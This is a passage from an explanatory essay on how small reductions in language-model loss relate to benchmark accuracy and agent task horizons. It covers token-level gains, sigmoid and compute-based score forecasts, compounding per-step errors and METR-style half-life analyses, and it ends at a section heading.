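$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the gains and losses cancel completely. The team compared each point in training with the point at twice as many steps. Early in training, as the average loss began to fall much more slowly, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of the change on a token shrank only from 0.75 to 0.5 nats. By the end of this period, gains averaging 0.26 nats and losses averaging 0.24 left a net improvement of 0.025 nats. The paper calls this zero-sum learning and attributes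 it to gradients that pull in opposite directions, so that a parameter change that helps some tokens harms others.

If gains and losses cancelled as strongly between the two models of the reference step, the net 0.016 nats would be the difference between average gains of about 0.17 and average losses of about 0.15. These figures are only illustrative, because they rely on a measurement made within single runs of small models. Much of the movement in token losses is probably noise. Lin and colleagues found that the loss on many tokens keeps fluctuating during training, so a token's loss can rise from one checkpoint to the next without the model having forgotten anything. Still, individual predictions can change a lot even when the average loss changes little.

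Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, looked at how gains vary with the difficulty of a token. They compared pairs of models that differed in the size of the random numbers with which training starts. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, the smaller setting makes these numbers about 45 times smaller than usual. On a validation set of 4 billion tokens, they calculated for each correct token

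$$\Delta^{\text{sym}}p = \frac{2\,(p_{\text{small}}-p_{\text{standard}})}{p_{\text{small}}+p_{\text{standard}}}$$

which is positive when the model with the small start gave the token more probability. Most tokens changed little or got slightly worse, and a minority improved substantially.

The team then sorted the tokens into ten equal groups by difficulty, using the average of the two models' losses. The gain was largest for moderately to highly difficult tokens and smaller for the hardest ones. According to the paper, the hardest tokens are typically noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model can predict. In a short derivation about a quadratic function, the tokens that showed clear improvement included the derivative, the slope and the position of the critical point, all of which follow from earlier lines.

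Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because an easy token that the standard model already gives a probability of 95 per cent can't gain much. This limit doesn't explain the low gains on the hardest tokens, which support the view that much of what is hardest to predict is noise. With two changes to the architecture that let the small start take full effect, the separate improvements in the paper add up to a loss about 0.08 nats lower for models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 2.7 to 7.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but hardly changed on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning. However, the cause was a change in how training starts, and a larger model might not improve on the same tokens.

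Noise is also hard to tell apart from material that a model can't yet learn. In the arithmetic experiments, Wang and colleagues took problems that their network had not learned by the end of a long reference run and replaced the answers with random wrong ones. They then resumed training from an earlier point, with these problems making up 5 per cent of the data. The loss on other problems fell almost exactly as before. Over the next 10,000 steps, correct answers to very hard problems helped that network no more than random ones did, although the problems had definite solutions. The hardest tokens for a small model probably include both noise and material that a larger model could learn.

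This makes it risky to extrapolate from small models. These teams tracked gains token by token only in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and the reference step ends at 7.5 trillion. A model at that scale has presumably already learned most of what is moderately difficult for a small model. Its next gains would have to come from tokens that the teams either classed as noise or didn't see any model learn.

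### Whether these tokens carry ability

Better prediction of code and long-range dependencies plausibly makes a model more capable, but this needs separate evidence. One test is whether a loss that gives more weight to such tokens predicts benchmark scores better than the plain average does.

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) gave a weight to each token in 550 example texts taken from benchmarks. They calculated the weighted loss of more than 50 open models on these texts and fitted an S-shaped curve from weighted loss to benchmark score. A program alternated between refitting the curve and adjusting the weights to bring the predicted scores closer to the real ones, producing a separate set of weights for each benchmark. The team mostly used smaller models for the fit and then predicted the scores of larger ones, such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B.

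The paper reports mean squared errors. Their square roots, in percentage points of benchmark score, are easier to read:

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 4.8 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.9 | 27.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | 5.8 | 16.4 |

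Weighting the tokens reduced the error by a large factor on five of the six benchmarks and increased it slightly on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. In one of the reasoning puzzles, several people swap coloured balls and the model must work out who ends up with which. The fitted weights were high on tokens that a model can predict only by keeping track of the swaps.

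These results probably exaggerate the difference. The plain average did badly partly because the test mixed model families trained on very different data, some on much more Chinese text than others. It might have done much better among models from one family. The weighted loss also had an advantage, because the fitting procedure had far more adjustable numbers than models to fit. It would have matched the smaller models' scores almost regardless of whether the weights meant anything, so only the predictions for the larger models count as evidence. And since the weights are derived from benchmark scores, a high weight shows only that the loss on a token correlates with the score, not that predicting the token well causes a higher score.

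Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, make a cleaner comparison by building versions of the same forecasting method with and without information about single tokens. Their forecaster is a small neural network that receives a language model's benchmark accuracy over the first 20 per cent of a training run and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens of text. It then predicts the accuracy over the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves, the usual S-shaped way to relate average loss to score, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss rather than a forecast of it.

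That is a 44 per cent reduction in error, and a version of the network given only the past accuracies achieved about 90 per cent of it. Adding the token probabilities supplied the remaining tenth, or about 0.16 percentage points. Adding them cut the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points on HellaSwag, but only from 2.11 to 2.02 on MMLU. Adding the average probability instead of the individual ones gave no overall benefit, and it made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten benchmarks that the paper lists separately.

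So the losses on individual tokens contain information about ability that the average lacks, though only a modest amount in this test. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, in which the model chooses among given answers, and the result could differ for tasks in which it has to write a long solution. Hu and colleagues also haven't worked out what their network picks up from the token probabilities. It may be responding to the hard, context-dependent tokens that Hang and colleagues describe, or to something as simple as how widely the losses are spread.

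## How loss turns into a test score

A multiple-choice test marks a model correct on a question only if it assigns the right option a higher probability than every wrong one, with no partial credit. The model's loss can therefore fall a long way without changing its score, and then a small further drop can change it.

### One question

Suppose a test asks which gas plants absorb to make sugar and offers four options. A common way to test a model that has only been pretrained is to compute the probability it gives each option as the text after the question. Most of its probability goes to other continuations, such as "plants absorb", so all four options get small probabilities. The table shows invented figures for five models.

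| Model | Carbon dioxide (right) | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Hydrogen | Loss on the right answer (nats) | Right option's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 3.91 | 33% | 0 |
| B | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.58 | 43% | 0 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.51 | 45% | 1 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 80% | 1 |
| E | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 3.22 | 41% | 0 |

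From A to B, the loss on the right answer falls by 0.34 nats, but the mark stays at zero. From B to C, the loss falls by only 0.07 nats, which is enough to make carbon dioxide more likely than oxygen, so the model earns the mark. From C to D, the loss falls by another 1.2 nats, but the mark doesn't change.

Model E gives the right answer a higher probability than Model C does but still gets the question wrong. It might have learned that the answer must be a common gas, which would also make oxygen, a wrong answer, more probable.

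### The wrong options

Cases like model E are one reason test scores are harder to forecast than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They converted the log-probability of the right option to a probability, then to a share of the probability on all the options, and finally to a mark. At each stage, they measured how closely the result followed training compute.

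On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. The right option's share had a correlation that high for only about 40 per cent. Converting shares to marks weakened the correlation with compute further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The link between loss and test score weakens most when the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a probability of 0.4 on the right one of four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Using the Brier score, a graded measure that adds up squared errors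 in the probabilities, didn't restore the link, because it also depends on the wrong options.

The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. If moving probability from nitrogen to oxygen puts oxygen ahead of carbon dioxide, the right answer, the model loses a mark. A shift between wrong options on another question that leaves the right answer on top doesn't add a mark to make up for it.

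The wrong options make results on single questions erratic, but accuracy on a whole benchmark is much more predictable, at least when the models share a training recipe. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark accuracy with several simpler measures, including the log-probability of the right answer and the loss on held-out text. For most of these measures, an S-shaped curve accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

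### The S-shaped curve and the chance floor

A multiple-choice benchmark score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the right option first. A very weak model chooses for reasons unrelated to the question, such as how common the words in an option are. It gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by luck, and modest improvements in prediction make it lose right answers about as often as it gains them. A very strong model already gets most questions right, so its score has little room to rise. Between these extremes, a model misses many questions by scoring the right option only slightly below its choice, and a small fall in loss can correct a lot of these answers at once.

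The usual formula for this pattern is a sigmoid that starts at the score a guesser would get:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

L is the task loss, the model's loss on the test's correct answers. The chance floor c is 0.25 for questions with four options. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between chance and perfect, and the slope k sets how sharply the score rises around that point. The curve is steep when the questions are similar in difficulty, because the model starts answering them correctly at about the same time. A wide range of difficulty makes it more gradual.

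With c = 0.25 and a slope of 20 per nat, the score develops like this as the task loss falls in steps of 0.1 nats:

| Task loss relative to the midpoint (nats) | Accuracy | Gain from the last 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 25.2% | |
| +0.2 | 26.3% | 1 point |
| +0.1 | 33.9% | 8 points |
| 0 | 62.5% | 29 points |
| −0.1 | 91.1% | 29 points |
| −0.2 | 98.7% | 8 points |
| −0.3 | 99.8% | 1 point |

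The same fall in loss can raise the score by about 1 point or about 29, depending on the model's starting loss. A fall of 0.016 nats in the task loss, the size of the drop in the reference step, would raise the score by about 6 points at the midpoint and by less than a tenth of a point at the top or bottom of the table.

The floor makes low scores misleading. A model with 25 per cent on a four-option test may know nothing, or it may be just short of a steep rise, and the score alone can't show which. To compare tests with different numbers of options, researchers often subtract the floor and rescale:

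$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

On a test with four options, a score of 40 per cent becomes 20 per cent when scores are rescaled so that the floor, the score expected from guessing, counts as zero and a perfect score stays at 100. The real floor isn't always exactly one divided by the number of options, so Krajewski and colleagues estimated it for each test by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores.

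### Forecasting in two steps

Meta used the sigmoid to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would do before training it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the method, and the 2024 report gives two steps:

1. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, took the best one at each budget, and fitted a line relating their task loss to training compute.
2. It then fitted a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy, using both these models and the older Llama 2 models, which had far more compute.

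Extending the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave a task loss for the planned model with 405 billion parameters, and the sigmoid converted that loss into a score. Meta published the forecast for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, where the prediction was only slightly too low despite extrapolating over nearly four orders of magnitude in compute. The Llama 2 models made this easier because their scores covered the upper part of the curve, which Meta would otherwise have had to guess from models that were barely above chance.

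In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two much larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. The small models took about 1 per cent of the larger ones' compute. For the first step, predicting task loss, they used the Chinchilla formula with separate constants for each benchmark.

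The team predicted four of the eight scores to within about 2 points, including MMLU to within 0.6. Its predictions for ARC Challenge, where Meta's forecast was so accurate, were 10 to 11 points too low. The average error was about 4 points. Errors were generally larger on tests where the loss was noisier from one checkpoint to the next, and the team blamed this noise for the error on ARC Challenge. A single accurate forecast on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the method, and other teams have documented cases in which the method fails.

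Accuracy also depends on how the questions are laid out. In the experiments above, the model never sees the options side by side. In the more common layout, it sees all four and answers with a letter. When Bhagia and colleagues tested their two large models this way during training, accuracy stayed at chance until around step 70,000 for the smaller model and step 20,000 for the larger one. It then rose rapidly on every benchmark at once and grew steadily after that. Since the benchmarks cover unrelated subjects, the models were probably learning to answer with letters rather than learning the subjects. No sigmoid function of task loss fitted the whole accuracy curve.

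### Measured slopes

The slope of 20 in the example is invented, but Bhagia and colleagues published slopes they measured. They express loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. This unit allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) explains a closely related measure, bits per character, as the loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character.

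The table shows what the published formulas predict when training compute grows tenfold, from 2 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The results are approximate because the constants in the formulas are rounded.

| Benchmark | Slope (per bit per byte) | Fall in task loss (bits per byte) | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 12.7 | 0.07 | 58% → 73% |
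| Social IQa (social reasoning) | 7.2 | 0.07 | 49% → 54% |
| PIQA (practical physics) | 5.0 | 0.08 | 70% → 74% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.8 | 0.15 | 33% → 40% |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 2.2 | 0.20 | 52% → 61% |

HellaSwag had by far the largest gain in accuracy despite one of the smallest falls in task loss, because its curve is steep and the models were close to the midpoint. Task loss on MMLU fell twice as far, but accuracy rose less than half as much.

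These slopes are much gentler than the one in the example. At about 4.7 bytes per token, one bit per byte is about 3.3 nats per token, so the measured slopes run from 0.7 to 3.9 per nat. A fall of 0.1 nats from the midpoint would add about 7 points on HellaSwag instead of 29, and a fall of 0.016 nats would add about 1 point. Questions in multiple-choice benchmarks vary widely in difficulty, so a sudden jump in the total score is unlikely unless the task loss falls much faster than the general loss.

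It can fall faster. For the same tenfold run, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a drop of 0.22 nats per token on general text, or about 0.07 bits per byte. The task loss on HellaSwag fell about as fast as that, on MMLU about twice as fast and on CommonsenseQA about three times as fast. (The general law comes from different training text, so these ratios are rough.)

The ratio also changes with scale, because each task loss has its own exponents and its own floor. If the fits held all the way to the reference step, loss on general text would fall by 0.016 nats per token over that step, while task loss would fall by about 0.085 on MMLU, roughly five times as much, and by about 0.008 on Social IQa, half as much. The reference step starts at about 250,000 times the compute of the largest run used for these fits, so the figures only illustrate how much the drops in task loss and general loss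 could differ.

The training text also strongly affects task loss. Krajewski and colleagues trained one set of models on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, and another only on web pages from C4. The C4 models improved steadily with compute on several tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Choosing training text to suit a test can reduce the compute needed to do well on it. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models trained on web pages that resembled benchmark questions matched the scores of a strong baseline with about half the compute.

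A different definition of task loss can make the slope much steeper. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, by measuring the right option's share of the probability across all the options instead of its probability alone. On PIQA, where each question has two options, this loss only had to fall from 0.69 to 0.65 nats for accuracy to rise from chance (50 per cent) to 83 per cent. Such a steep slope makes accuracy harder to forecast, because it magnifies any error in the predicted loss. For the 13-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, an error of 4.7 per cent in this loss became an error of 19.5 per cent in accuracy.

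### Scores plotted against general loss

Forecasters can also skip the task loss and predict scores directly from the loss on general text. When Bhagia and colleagues did this using C4, their average error fell from 3.6 to 2.2 points for the smaller target model and from 4.2 to 3.2 for the larger one. Task loss still gave better predictions on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions and so the most reliable scores. General loss worked well partly because all the models came from one family and were trained on the same mixture of text.

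Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, dealt with the noise in single benchmarks by averaging the error over 17 of them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives the form of their curve, which in slightly different letters is

$$\text{error}(L) = \varepsilon - b\,e^{-gL}$$

Here L is the loss on general text, ε is the error of a model that knows nothing, and b and g are constants fitted to the data. The exponential grows as L falls, so each drop in loss removes more errors than an equal drop before it. The curve is nearly the same as the lower part of a sigmoid, well below the midpoint. It has no ceiling, so it can't hold for models that already answer most questions correctly.

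In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) saw the same acceleration in 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They subtracted chance accuracy from each model's score on many tests, averaged the results, and plotted the average against loss. At lower losses, a smaller drop in loss came with the same gain in accuracy. Loss and average accuracy were tightly related even though the models' training ranged from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

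That is direct evidence that small drops in loss can become more valuable as models improve, but only over the range that Sardana and colleagues tested. Their models had up to 6 billion parameters and scored near chance on many of the tests, where an S-shaped curve gets steeper. A frontier model would score near the top of the same tests, where the curve flattens. Equal drops in loss can keep producing larger and larger gains only if testers keep moving to harder questions.

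Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found that gains in benchmark scores did not accelerate as loss fell. The title refers to compression because a language model can be used to compress text, and its loss is the number of bits it needs to store that text. They measured the bits per character that 31 public models needed for recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. The results lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 points, even though the models came from many organisations and differed in size, design and training text. If the relationship is linear, equal drops in loss bring equal gains in score, so a very small drop would always bring a very small gain.

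The line and the sigmoid can be reconciled, because over the middle three-fifths of its rise, a sigmoid that starts at 25 per cent stays within about 1.3 points of a straight line, well within the 3.1 points of scatter. Averaging tests with different midpoints straightens the curve further. Huang and colleagues also left out weak models because their scores were too noisy, which removed most of the flat part at the bottom. At the top, HellaSwag followed the line less closely, and they suggested that this was because the models' average accuracy had already passed 80 per cent.

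Their result also depends on measuring loss on the right kind of text. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or general knowledge scores with loss on code. For school maths problems that the models solved by writing short Python programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone. They excluded the Qwen models from the mathematics comparison because these had probably seen some of the test questions in training. The straight line is good evidence about capable models in the middle of a test's range, but little evidence about what happens when a model first rises above chance.

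### From compute straight to accuracy

Every step in a forecast adds its own error, so Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss altogether. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, keeping the number of training tokens per parameter fixed at 20 for their main result. For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted a formula with two constants:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

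Q is the accuracy, corrected for chance on multiple-choice tests, and C is the training compute. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same factor every time. Accuracy itself then follows an S-shaped curve. If the factor were 0.66, the same as for the reducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla law, successive tests at different levels of difficulty would change like this:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after ten times more compute | Gain |
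|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 10% | 22% | 12 points |
| 37% | 52% | 15 points |
| 70% | 79% | 9 points |
| 90% | 93% | 3 points |

The factor of 0.66 is an assumption, since each benchmark has its own exponent. Unlike the scaling law for loss, the formula has no irreducible term, because most test questions have a definite answer and a good enough model could in principle get them all right. Scores can therefore keep rising after the total loss levels off. Real benchmarks contain some wrong or ambiguous answers, so Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version of the formula that caps the score below 100%.

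Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicting the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 1.5 points. The two-step method, fitted to the same runs, missed by 4.7 points with a sigmoid and 4.4 with a straight line. They attribute its larger errors to the second step, which magnifies errors in the predicted loss.

Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average error rose above 30 points. But their merged formula had seven constants fitted to the final scores of only 16 small models, and the fitted formula for CommonsenseQA didn't depend on model size at all. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants, used many more runs, and kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed. The disagreement probably comes more from how much data each team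 had per constant than from whether loss is a useful intermediate step.

A factor of 6.7 is also less than the tenfold reference step, and much less than the range of Meta's forecast. Krajewski and colleagues report that the formula becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that differs from test to test, and they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. So the formula can't predict when a model will first score above chance. They also have no explanation for why accuracy should follow this formula. Its largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution and one wrong token can make the answer wrong.

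## Why small gains per step lengthen the tasks a model can finish

A multiple-choice question takes one right choice, but a written solution or a computer program takes a long run of them. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and any mistake ruins the result. It gets through two steps with probability p × p and through n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the longest task it can finish with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

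$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The horizon length H is the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, usually set at 0.5. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, H is 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps, and at 99.5 per cent it is 138.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success (steps) | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
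| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles the horizon, though the gain would look negligible on a test of single steps. This is because it halves the error rate, and when errors are rare the horizon is close to 0.693 divided by the error rate. At 50 per cent accuracy, the same half-point gain lengthens the horizon by only 1.5 per cent.

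The formula also makes the horizon inversely proportional to the loss per step, if the model picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities. For a step of one token, −ln p is then the model's loss on that token, and for a longer step it is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A step with only one right answer has no irreducible loss, so all of its loss can shrink. If it shrank by 34 per cent, as the reducible loss on general text does in the reference step, the model could finish tasks about 1.5 times as long. That gain is much larger than one would expect from a 0.85 per cent drop in loss, but doubling the horizon this way would take nearly 50 times as much compute.

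Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that scores on short tasks make progress look slower than it is. They note that people often read it instead as a warning that errors pile up. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Both readings get the arithmetic right, since any accuracy below 100 per cent means failure at some length, and that length is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy near 100 per cent. The paper's further claim, that horizons can grow exponentially, holds only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, which the formula gives no reason to expect.

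### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how reliably a model carries out a plan, separately from whether it can devise one or knows the relevant facts. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. The total starts at zero. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it and reports the new total. If the first two words are "chair" (14) and "river" (−30), the correct replies are 14 and −16. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any mistake is an error of execution.

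The team tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to make a mistake in half its runs.

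Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the gains didn't appear to shrink with size. A test of single additions would not have shown this, because most of the models would have scored close to 100 per cent. The team chose not to fit a scaling law because it had at most four sizes per family. It also tried taking a majority vote over several answers from one model, which helped much less than using a larger model, so the larger models' advantage doesn't come only from averaging out random slips.

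### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy also fell during a run. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the transcript or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

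Both causes mattered. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though larger models lost less, and open models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost none. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further in models of every size, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. This may happen because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of bad arithmetic is most likely to be followed by more bad arithmetic. Larger models are better at continuing text, so scale alone may not fix the problem.

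However, self-conditioning can't explain the short horizons. The paper counts a run as successful only until its first mistake, and before then the transcript contains no mistakes for the model to copy. The effect matters in tasks where an early mistake isn't fatal, because it makes recovery less likely. The team read published records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but it concedes that deciding which steps count as wrong in such tasks is subjective.

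Thinking models, which write out their working before they answer, didn't show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also work through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Ordinary models improved when the team showed them only the last few turns, which is enough context for a running total but not for most work. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

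### How far thinking extends a single answer

Sinha and colleagues then gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without writing out their working, even the largest ordinary models failed on lists of more than six words. Thinking models did far better. The last column below comes from applying the horizon formula in reverse, with s = 0.8.

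| Model | Longest list (steps) | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude 4 Sonnet in task length corresponds to a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step. These implied accuracies are rough, since a model can catch mistakes while it is thinking. A network might also learn a shortcut for adding a list of numbers, because they can be added in any order. The team therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where the order matters. Models couldn't multiply even two matrices without working through intermediate steps, but they could multiply many more when they did.

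Much of this gain came after pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when answering directly, while R1, its thinking version, completed over 100. The experiments with model size are better evidence of the effect of scale.

The four models in the table date from 2025, and newer frontier models don't seem to have published scores on this test, but later experiments have looked at related tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 calls to outside tools, each depending on the last. To have an even chance of completing all 196 steps without error, a model must get each step right 99.65 per cent of the time. The paper presents its result as evidence against the idea that compounding errors make such long sequences infeasible, although it made the arithmetic reliable by comparing repeated answers to each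 small operation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which returns to the Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, points out that the MD5 model sometimes lost count of which round it was in. Models in the newer experiments wrote out a counter explicitly, and the counter didn't slip in this way.

### A steep rise built from gradual ones

Compounding can also make steady progress look abrupt. On a seven-step task, a model that is 50 per cent accurate at each step has a 0.8 per cent chance of finishing, while one that is 89 per cent accurate has a 44 per cent chance. Exact-match scoring has the same effect on any answer several tokens long, since every token must be correct.

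Son, Ko and Choi (2025) may have found an example in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*. They wrote programs that generate two kinds of question and published 50 of each. The first kind takes five steps to answer. It describes a date by reference to a Korean holiday and asks for a related date, often in the lunar calendar. The second kind takes up to seven steps and asks for a person's zodiac animal, which the model has to find by working out the person's age from clues such as school years and polite forms of speech.

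Models trained with less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP scored close to zero. Above that, scores rose steeply, to 45 per cent for OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o compared each answer with a worked solution and identified the step where the answer went wrong. For each step, Son and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the accuracy of all but the five best models. The lines predicted the accuracy of those five at every step except the last. Since the last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, the team suggests that accumulated errors, not a new ability, caused the jump in scores.

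Accumulated errors don't fully explain that pattern. If errors build up from step to step, the curve for the sixth step should bend nearly as much as the curve for the seventh, and a straight line should stop fitting well at an earlier step. The evidence is also limited to 100 questions and 20 models, whose developers used different amounts of Korean text. It shows that the total can rise steeply while the parts improve gradually, but it doesn't establish that pⁿ produced the rise.

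### A half-life for AI agents

By design, every step of the running total is equally hard and every mistake counts. Tests on more varied work use agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, such as running programs and reading files. The best-known measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a logistic curve to the agents' successes and failures.

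*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that pⁿ fits METR's data about as well when n is minutes of human working time instead of steps. Under this model, an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute's worth of work, so its chance of success has a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks.

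If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the length of task that an agent finishes 80 per cent of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32 per cent, of the length it finishes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 per cent, which is within the margin of error. But Ord compared the curves without a formal statistical test, and noticed that people didn't follow the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk predicts a success rate of 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent.

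In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. Another researcher had refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

S is the chance of finishing a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the task length that the agent finishes half the time. The risk of failure stays constant during a task if k = 1 and declines if k is below 1. Every agent's k was below 1, typically about 0.6, while people's was about 0.37. Newer agents had a lower risk of failure throughout the task, but their k was nearly the same as that of older agents.

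| | Success at twice T₅₀ | Success at ten times T₅₀ | Length finished 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (k = 1) | 25% | 0.1% | 1/69 of T₅₀ |
| Agents (k = 0.6) | 35% | 6% | 1/1,160 of T₅₀ |
| People (k = 0.37) | 41% | 20% | 1/93,000 of T₅₀ |

A lower k means better results on very long tasks and worse results on very short ones. The last column extrapolates far beyond the data. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its estimate of the task length that agents can complete 99 per cent of the time is about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete at that level of reliability.

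### Some steps are harder than others

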